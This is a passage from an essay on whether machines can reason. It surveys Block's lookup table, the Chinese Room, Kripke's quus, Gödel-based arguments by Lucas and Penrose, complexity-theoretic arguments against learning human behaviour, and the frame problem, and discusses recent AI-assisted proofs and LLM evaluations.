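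Block's machine could chat sensibly for an hour about anything, yet he credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

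Block's machine also shows a limit of testing for reasoning by changing the premises. Its answers would change correctly, although it only matches strings of letters. A pattern of correct answers is therefore evidence that a system's conclusions depend on the support for them, but a system can produce that pattern without such dependence.

A machine's answers can still be very good evidence that it reasons, because nobody could build a table containing all of them. If a questioner chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the table would need to hold 10^90 conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that handles a vast range of new problems cannot have stored all the answers, so it must work at least some of them out.

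Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working out its answers as people do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. He denies that the lookup table is intelligent because its processing is so poor, not because it is unlike ours.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program, however sophisticated, would not by itself give a machine understanding. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people can infer that he didn't, and so could the program.

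Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer following the same rules would do only what he did, so he concludes that it would not understand the story either. It would have syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, the meaning of those symbols.

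The systems reply is that Searle is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which is far from obvious. Parts of us do things that we don't know how to do. Our visual system, for example, judges how far away objects are by comparing the images from our two eyes. But supporters of the systems reply also need some reason besides the quality of its answers to think that the memorised program understands, since Searle disputes that good answers are enough.

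Supporters of the robot reply accept that symbols alone may not be enough for understanding, and propose connecting the computer to a camera, arms and legs. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. However, the reply's supporters think that the robot's symbols get their meaning from their connections to things in the world, which exist whether or not Searle knows about them.

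Searle also considers a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he argues, so the simulation would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. If he is right, the argument from brain simulation could succeed and the resulting machine would still not understand.

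Searle does not think understanding requires anything beyond the physical world. He calls people machines and accepts that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, possibly with a different chemistry. But he does not identify those powers, so it is hard to know whether a computer lacks them.

### Could anything physical add?

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, makes a more radical argument that applies to brains as well as computers. He claims that some thinking, such as adding or making a valid deduction, has a definite form that settles the right answer in every possible case, and that no physical process has such a form. He concludes that this thinking cannot be wholly physical.

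To show that physical processes are indefinite, Ross borrows an operation called "quus" from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a calculator has only ever worked with numbers below 57, its answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Trying larger numbers does not solve the problem, because some other operation will differ from addition only for numbers that the calculator will not reach before it wears out. Ross concludes that the calculator never really adds, or adds only "the way puppets walk".

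Critics might say that people don't really add either. Ross replies that if our thoughts only approximated valid forms, none of our arguments would be valid, and there would be no logic or mathematics. Denying that we add also requires a definite idea of what adding is, which is itself a thought of the kind in dispute.

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), Peter Dillard rejects Ross's argument. According to Edward Feser's *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), one of Dillard's objections is that there is a definite physical difference between a circuit that computes "and" and one that computes "or". Feser, who defends Ross, replies that the physical facts do not settle whether a circuit is computing "and" or is a faulty version of something else, because that depends on what its designer intended.

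Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, which is the main difficulty for Ross. Nothing in someone's past calculations, sensations or mental images seems to determine that they meant plus rather than quus. If the puzzle shows that calculators do not add, it appears to show the same about us. Feser answers that the puzzle affects sensations and images but not concepts, which philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas distinguish from both. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think concepts are more than brain processes. Ross also treats our inability to add extremely long numbers as an accidental limitation, but counts a calculator's finite range against it.

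Feser (2026) gives a simpler version of this argument in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Feser objects that this definition cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as "yellow metal" cannot distinguish gold from pyrite. He thinks intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one to another.

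He argues that computers only mimic this, and that we know it from how they work. Algorithms respond to the physical form of a word such as "love", not to its meaning. He compares this to Penn and Teller's stage magic, which will never be real magic however impressive it becomes, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. In the same way, more data or a better algorithm would only make the computer's illusion more convincing.

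The comparison works for magic because real magic, by definition, does not happen by ordinary means, but the two sides disagree about whether reasoning can. A nerve cell also responds to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so Feser's argument would rule out reasoning by brains unless something non-physical were involved. Feser believes something non-physical is involved, for Ross's reasons, but someone who rejects Ross's argument has little reason to accept Feser's. Developers also aim for more than mimicry, since they train reasoning models to give correct answers, whether or not those answers sound human.

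### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle argues that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us.

The usual reply is that simulating a calculation produces a real answer, even though simulating a storm produces no water. If a program simulates a student proving a theorem and prints every step, the result is a proof that a mathematician can check like any other. Reasoning seems to resemble calculation in this respect, because it produces a conclusion rather than a physical substance.

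Searle anticipated the reply that minds and computers, unlike storms, both process information. He answers that if processing information involves knowing what the information is about, then computers do not do it. If it only means turning inputs into outputs that an observer could interpret, then stomachs and rainstorms do it too. This is a good objection to treating all information processing as thought, but reasoning is more specific than turning inputs into outputs. A program that works out where the food is will correctly change its conclusion when the evidence changes, and will do so across many different problems, which a stomach does not do however someone interprets it.

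Kempt and Lavie apply this view to reasoning models. They describe reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others before they grasp any principles, and adults use shortcuts they could not justify. Without the words "one's own", the definition would include Block's table.

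Kempt and Lavie concede that the models perform only a subset of human reasoning, and that a single wrong step can spoil everything that follows. They write that some reasoning takes great effort or is impossible without understanding. They also seem to accept that a system working by probabilities cannot make strictly valid deductions. That concession looks unnecessary, because an argument's validity depends on its premises and conclusion, not on how anyone arrived at it. Such a system may be unreliable at deduction, as people are.

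### Reasoning, understanding and consciousness

These arguments are easier to assess once we separate reasoning from understanding and consciousness, which people often confuse with it. Understanding is grasping what words or thoughts are about, and consciousness is having experiences, such as the taste of coffee. The three need not occur together. A schoolchild can do long division correctly without understanding why the method works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language.

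| Argument | Mainly concerns | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tables and universal machines | Reasoning | A machine can carry out at least some deductions |
| Brain simulation | All three, if functionalism is true | Nothing in principle prevents a machine from matching a brain |
| Imitation game | Thinking in general, with consciousness set aside | Good enough conversation is a reason to credit a machine with thought |
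| Jefferson's sonnet | Consciousness | Writing well does not show that a machine feels anything |
| Giant lookup table | Reasoning | The right answers can come from a process that does not reason |
| Chinese Room | Understanding | Running a program is not enough for understanding |
| Plus and quus | Reasoning | Nothing wholly physical can add or make a valid deduction |
| Stage magic | Reasoning and understanding | Computers can only mimic intelligence |
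| Simulated reasoning is reasoning | Reasoning | Some reasoning does not need understanding |

Searle's argument counts against machine reasoning only if reasoning requires understanding. There is some reason to think it does. Evidence supports a conclusion because of what each is about, and if a computer's symbols are about nothing, it has neither evidence nor conclusions, only marks that we interpret. Someone who takes this view can consistently say that no program reasons, but they would have to say so even of a program that solved every new problem correctly and changed its answers whenever the evidence changed.

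Ross's and Feser's arguments also do not depend on how well a machine performs. Landgrebe and Smith, however, predict that machines will be unable to handle material unlike anything in their training, so a machine that reliably handled such material would prove them wrong.

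## Do mathematical theorems show that machines cannot match human reasoning?

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at certain tasks, but other critics claim to have mathematical proofs of machines' limits. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem in logic that no machine could match human mathematicians, even with unlimited time and memory. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that training a machine to reproduce human thought would take an impossible amount of time.

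### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a machine could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it. The strengthened theorem states that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

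Gödel gave each statement and each proof a code number. This turns "this is a proof of that statement" into a relation between two numbers, like "this number divides that one", so statements about numbers can also be about proofs. For any system F, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G".

Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and a calculation inside F would confirm that this number codes a proof of G. F would then prove both G and its negation, and so be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. G is then true, because it states that F does not prove G.

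Adding G to the axioms does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### From the theorem to the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine matches my mathematical ability.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
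3. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the machine cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, G.
4. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So I can do something that the machine cannot, and it does not match me after all.
6. The same argument works against any machine, so my mind is not a machine.

Lucas thought of this as a contest. Whatever machine his opponent proposed, he would look for its Gödel sentence.

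Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he put it in terms of computations that never stop. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and mathematicians can see why. Suppose they recognise such cases by following a procedure A that is sound, meaning it never gives a wrong result.

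Suppose all the programs that take one number as input are numbered, and C_q(n) is program q running on the number n. Let A be a program that takes q and n and stops only if it has established that C_q(n) never stops. When both inputs are the same number n, A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the numbered programs. If its number is k, then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k). If A(k, k) stopped, A would have established that C_k(k) never stops, even though C_k(k) would also have stopped. This is a contradiction, so we can conclude that C_k(k) never stops, but A cannot establish this.

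*Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not rely on a "knowably sound calculation procedure". He then suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate.

### Do people know that they are consistent?

The weak point is the claim that Lucas can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that the machine can prove this too. The machine cannot prove G itself, but neither can Lucas unless he can show that F is consistent. If F is complicated enough to match a human mathematician, he has no obvious way to do so.

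Even experts can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms that he took to be basic laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who had asserted the Gödel sentence of Frege's system in 1900, believing it to be a truth the system could not prove, would have been wrong.

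Lucas replied that people make mistakes but correct them, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem, in its usual form, concerns systems that never withdraw a theorem. Turing had made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, where he said that the theorems restrict machines that never make mistakes and that intelligence may require making some. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all machines at once.

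People seem to have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which Lucas cannot assert without contradicting himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but this hardly shows that they have a different kind of mind from his.

Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose I know that I am the formal system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound. I should then also trust the system F′, which is F plus the fact that I am F, and so accept the Gödel sentence of F′. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it was supposed to contain everything I could work out from knowing that I am F. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own reasoning to be sound. He argued that we should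 give up this assumption because it leads to a contradiction even if we don't assume that we are machines.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorems leave two possibilities. Either no machine matches a person's mathematical ability, or one does but the person cannot establish both which machine it is and that it is sound. Gödel himself had concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He favoured the first option but did not claim to have proved it.

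The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed Penrose's 1994 book and shared Penrose's doubts about computer models of the mind. He found technical errors in the book's logic, but his more important objection was that Penrose confused how mathematicians find proofs with what they can prove. Mathematicians use analogies, pictures and hunches rather than deriving the consequences of axioms one by one, but everything they ever prove may still follow from one set of axioms.

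Given these replies, Lucas and Penrose's argument supports only a limit on self-knowledge that would apply to people and machines alike. The replies show that Gödel's theorem does not rule out the mind being a machine, but they do not show that it is one.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Gödel's work does not show that computers cannot do mathematics. According to *Paradigms for computation*, many people concluded that it does because nobody can automate mathematics as a whole. AI has now provided counterexamples to that conclusion. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September 2026.

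The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the hypothesis was stated correctly and that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

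In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had seen a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. By his account, Claude then went further than he had, suggesting, for example, how long a chain of transformations called theta lifts the argument would need. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

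This does not refute Lucas and Penrose, because their argument never implied that a machine could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. The proof therefore lies inside one fixed formal system. A machine that listed every possible proof in order of length would have reached it eventually, though not in any realistic time. If Lean's system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

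The result does make Penrose's broader view less plausible. If mathematical insight depended on physics that no computer can simulate, we might have expected computers to struggle with the problems that demand the most insight, well before they reached anything like a Gödel sentence.

Pairing an AI model with a proof checker also illustrates Feferman's distinction between finding a proof and having one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are "fuzzy and statistical", with Lean's strictly literal checker. A model like Claude makes mistakes, so its output as a whole is not a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what it might suggest. The checker then accepts only what follows from the axioms, much as human mathematicians guess first and prove afterwards.

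Lean's users also face the problem of consistency. Mint reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. But by Gödel's second theorem, any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that this logic cannot prove. Mathematicians who trust Lean are making such an assumption. If they add it as a new axiom, they can derive the old system's Gödel sentence, but so can a program with the same axiom.

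No future result could show that people outdo every possible machine. People will only prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list of theorems, some program could print it.

The proofs are better evidence about whether machines can reason at all. Claude could not have copied a proof that nobody had published, and 17 million lines would not pass every check by luck. How original the ideas were is less clear. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result had mostly combined things that people had already toyed with. The proof of the full hypothesis seemed completely different to him at first glance.

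It is also unclear how far this ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Unlike in most fields, a program can check the answers in mathematics, which suits how developers train reasoning models.

### Learning to behave like a person

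The argument from computing time is about how long it would take to train a machine to reason as people do, assuming that such a machine is possible. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. If n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

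Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Her data contain no errors, she can have as many examples as she has time to collect, and she may use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

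Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D_n

- s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- D is the distribution that supplies the examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. D_n is the version for situations of length n.
- A(s) is what the program does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a human might show in situation s.
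- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

Dr Ingenia's method needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way. If there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like, a random guess is right 50% of the time. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 100 digits, she would need a program that is right 50.01% of the time.

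Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is intractable. You can draw samples from some distribution, each consisting of a string of n digits and a label that is 0 or 1. You know that either an efficient program of at most k digits predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size does better than chance by more than a negligible amount, 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. You have to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

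The proof supposes that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run her method many times, which produces many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If the best candidate clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

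If a perfect program exists, at least one run of her method will very probably find a program that does better than chance. If no perfect program exists, then no program does better than chance, so the method can't find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems are right. Under those assumptions, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

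Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable and that machine learning will not produce it in the foreseeable future. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as reasoning and language, because these also must handle an unlimited range of situations.

### The worst case and the human case

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that a problem in the argument by van Rooij and colleagues is intractable, but denies that this problem is learning human behaviour. They introduce D as the distribution of what people do, but in their proof D can be any distribution that an efficient process could generate, because Dr Ingenia's method has to work on whatever Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour but fail on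 those other distributions.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves, which rules out most ways of pairing positions with moves. The theorem shows that no fast method learns every pattern that an efficient process could generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are unlearnable.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics would be the same if D were a distribution of photographs and labels, yet neural networks learned to recognise these images years ago. He also gives a simpler example, learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which stays easy however large the images get. This example avoids a possible objection to the first, that ImageNet is limited in size while the theorem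 is about what happens as problems grow.

He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, or SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A SAT puzzle lists conditions joined by "or", and asks whether all of them can be true together. Suppose you are planning a dinner under three conditions:

- Ann is coming or Ben is coming.
- Ann is not coming or Cal is coming.
- Ben is not coming or Cal is not coming.

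If Ann comes, the second condition requires Cal to come, and the third requires Ben to stay away. This satisfies all three conditions, so it is a solution. Each step has the same form as the inference about the two cups.

Puzzles whose conditions have at most two parts are called 2-SAT, and they are tractable. You guess whether one person is coming and follow the consequences. If you reach a contradiction, you try the opposite guess, and if that fails too, there is no solution. If a guess causes no contradiction, you can keep it for good and move on to the people you haven't decided yet.

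When a condition has three parts, as in "Ann, Ben or Cal is coming", ruling out Ann still leaves two possibilities, so you have to keep guessing and may have to go back and change many of your guesses. With 100 guests, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations of who comes and who doesn't, and every known method takes exponentially long on some puzzles.

SAT is intractable in general, but some SAT puzzles, such as 2-SAT puzzles, are easy to solve, so the general result doesn't establish whether a particular puzzle is hard. Similarly, learning is intractable in general, but that doesn't establish whether human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has shown whether it is hard or easy.

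Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behaviour. A very fast method therefore exists for the distribution of human behaviour, because a method can ignore the data and print that program. An engineer who doesn't know the program can't use this method, but its existence shows that the proof depends on requiring a single method to work for every distribution.

The P versus NP problem also illustrates the gap between theory and practice. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits people expected from a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, even though nobody has found such a method.

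### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. One approach relies on people's ability to carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones designed to be unpredictable. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, a machine cannot learn to predict the results from any amount of data. Guerzhoy objects that if the key is missing from the data, this is not a natural or interesting problem, because learning will obviously fail when someone chooses the data to make it fail. If the data include the intermediate steps that people write down, learning may become much easier.

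A repaired proof would also have to account for a learner's built-in assumptions. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. There may be no equally suitable design for human behaviour in general, or people may never find one, but nobody has proved either claim.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either the usual belief about NP-hard problems is false or something extremely unlikely happened here. The argument is suggestive, but intractability concerns how the time needed grows with the size of a problem, and evolution solved the problem at only one size, over billions of years. The same point weakens the original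 argument, because the theorem does not specify how long it would take to learn behaviour as complex as ours.

### Are current systems decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI built in the near future a "decoy" that may look human-like but is not. They think a system that seems very human-like has not been tested rigorously enough. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists covered in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*. They warned researchers against replacing human participants with AI systems, and wrote that the sun would die before machine learning produced AGI.

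The article relies on the 2024 theorem and does not address Guerzhoy's objection. The closest thing to an answer is the earlier point that the proof covers only distributions that an efficient process could generate. Guerzhoy replies that many of these still resemble no human behaviour.

The 2024 paper also claims that current systems fail even the theorem's low standard of doing better than chance, which anyone can check. In typed conversation, chance means choosing characters at random, which almost never produces something a person might say. Chatbots routinely produce replies that a person might give. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that this success will not extend to more complex situations, but without the theorem they can only predict this, not prove it.

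The warning to psychologists does not depend on the theorem. A system can give the same answers as people for different reasons. GPT-4 seemed to do this on a puzzle, where moving the empty cell made its answers worse but not people's. Psychologists should therefore be careful about studying a language model instead of people to learn how people think.

But a poor model of human thought can still reason well. Chess programs beat every human player without playing as humans do, and most definitions of AGI concern what a system can accomplish, not how closely it resembles people. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, whereas Dr Ingenia's goal is to imitate people. Even a valid proof that no machine can learn to imitate people would leave open whether one can learn to solve the problems people solve.

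## Can a machine reason about situations that nobody has specified in advance?

Everyday problems rarely come with defined terms and fixed rules, as a mathematical conjecture does. Someone cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen knows thousands of facts about kitchens and has to act on the few that matter without being told which ones. Several critics of AI think machines will fail at this, however good they become at logic.

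### What a change leaves alone

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a problem with using logic to represent actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it in that place. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't specify whether moving an object changes its colour.

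A programmer can add rules, called frame axioms, to specify that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. Most actions don't change most properties, so a system with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules.

It would be better to have one general rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. But this rule has exceptions that nobody has listed in advance, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't handle such exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and they have more or less solved the technical problem.

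### The robot and the bomb

Philosophers saw a larger problem behind the technical one. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

Its designers build a new robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb goes off. So the designers build another, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while this robot is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list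 of things to ignore.

Labelling something as irrelevant takes time, and people don't seem to do it. We all know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but nobody considers this before making a sandwich. Dennett thinks that anyone who wants to explain thinking has to explain how people ignore such facts without first considering them, whether or not they are interested in robots.

A program can save time by updating only the facts that its action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard would then update only the cup's position. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot would still have the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard.

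Rules about relevance don't obviously help, because what is relevant depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. The program therefore has to recognise which context it is in, but to do that it must already have picked out the relevant features of the situation.

### Dreyfus on skill

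The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, took this regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts normally relevant to them. He called these descriptions frames. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objects that a program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and another to recognise when to use that one.

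Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because skill changes how a situation looks to them. A teacher notices the chalk marks on the blackboard and ignores the ones on the desks. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She has learned from experience what to respond to, rather than inferring it from stored facts about chalk and windows, and she treats everything else as unchanged.

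What stands out to someone also depends on their body, needs and culture. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if it included a detailed model of a body like ours, with similar desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought nobody had any chance of building one.

Dreyfus's claim that nobody can write this background down as rules has held up well. The best-known attempt was Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, quotes Dreyfus's observation that such a program takes longer to find what is relevant as it learns more, whereas people get quicker. Topper agrees, but is less convinced that intelligence needs a body. It is unclear why signals that reach a body should have a special status among all the data a machine could receive.

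### Fodor on abduction

Unlike Dreyfus, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the mind works largely by computation. But he doubted that computation could explain abduction, because almost any belief could turn out to matter. In the example of the breadcrumbs and the empty milk carton in the kitchen, the conclusion that a housemate left them might depend on whether she can drink milk, or on a radio report that last night's trains were cancelled, in which case she may never have got home.

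A program that checks a deduction with a truth table needs only the symbols in the argument. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, may need any belief the thinker has. Checking them all would take too long, and searching only some of them requires already knowing where to look. A fast search doesn't remove that requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that they are relevant.

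One reply is that people also miss things, so a machine could use shortcuts and sometimes be wrong. Fodor answered that this does not explain how the shortcuts include so much of what matters. He was right that nobody could explain it, but that does not show that no computer could do it.

### What language models changed

Training adjusts a language model's network so that whatever helps to predict the next token has more influence on the prediction, without a list of facts or explicit rules about relevance. Someone who asks a chatbot what to pack for a week in Iceland with a baby will usually get relevant suggestions, such as warm clothes and nappies. These models also don't have the slowdown that Dreyfus described. A network of a given size takes about as long to produce a token however many facts were in its training data, because it does not go through them one by one.

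Dennett's wagon would be a poor test of a language model, since the story is well known and probably in the training data. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models a new case. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that mimosa is in bloom in a park, that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and that trains are running late. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that a path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the delays relevant.

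Each model answered five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small models did much worse, and Microsoft's Phi-1 scored 0 every time.

This evidence is weak because Oka tested only one prompt, had no human scores for comparison, and used GPT-4o to mark all the answers, including its own. The prompt includes no map, so the best route is hard to determine. It also reduces the world to ten facts, which removes most of the frame problem. Dennett's first robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon, but nobody had narrowed down the facts it had to consider.

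Dreyfus's defenders can argue that language models get their ability to judge relevance from us, because people with bodies, homes and jobs wrote the training text and tended to mention what mattered to them. They are probably right about the source, but this suggests that a machine can learn much of the human background from a written record, which is more than Dreyfus allowed. His view remains more plausible for skills that people rarely put into words, such as carrying a full tray through a crowd.

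Dreyfus also asked what would make a neural network generalise as people do, given that any two things are similar in indefinitely many ways. His question is still relevant to GPT-4, which did worse on puzzles whose empty cell had moved, apparently because it had come to rely on a similarity that people would ignore.

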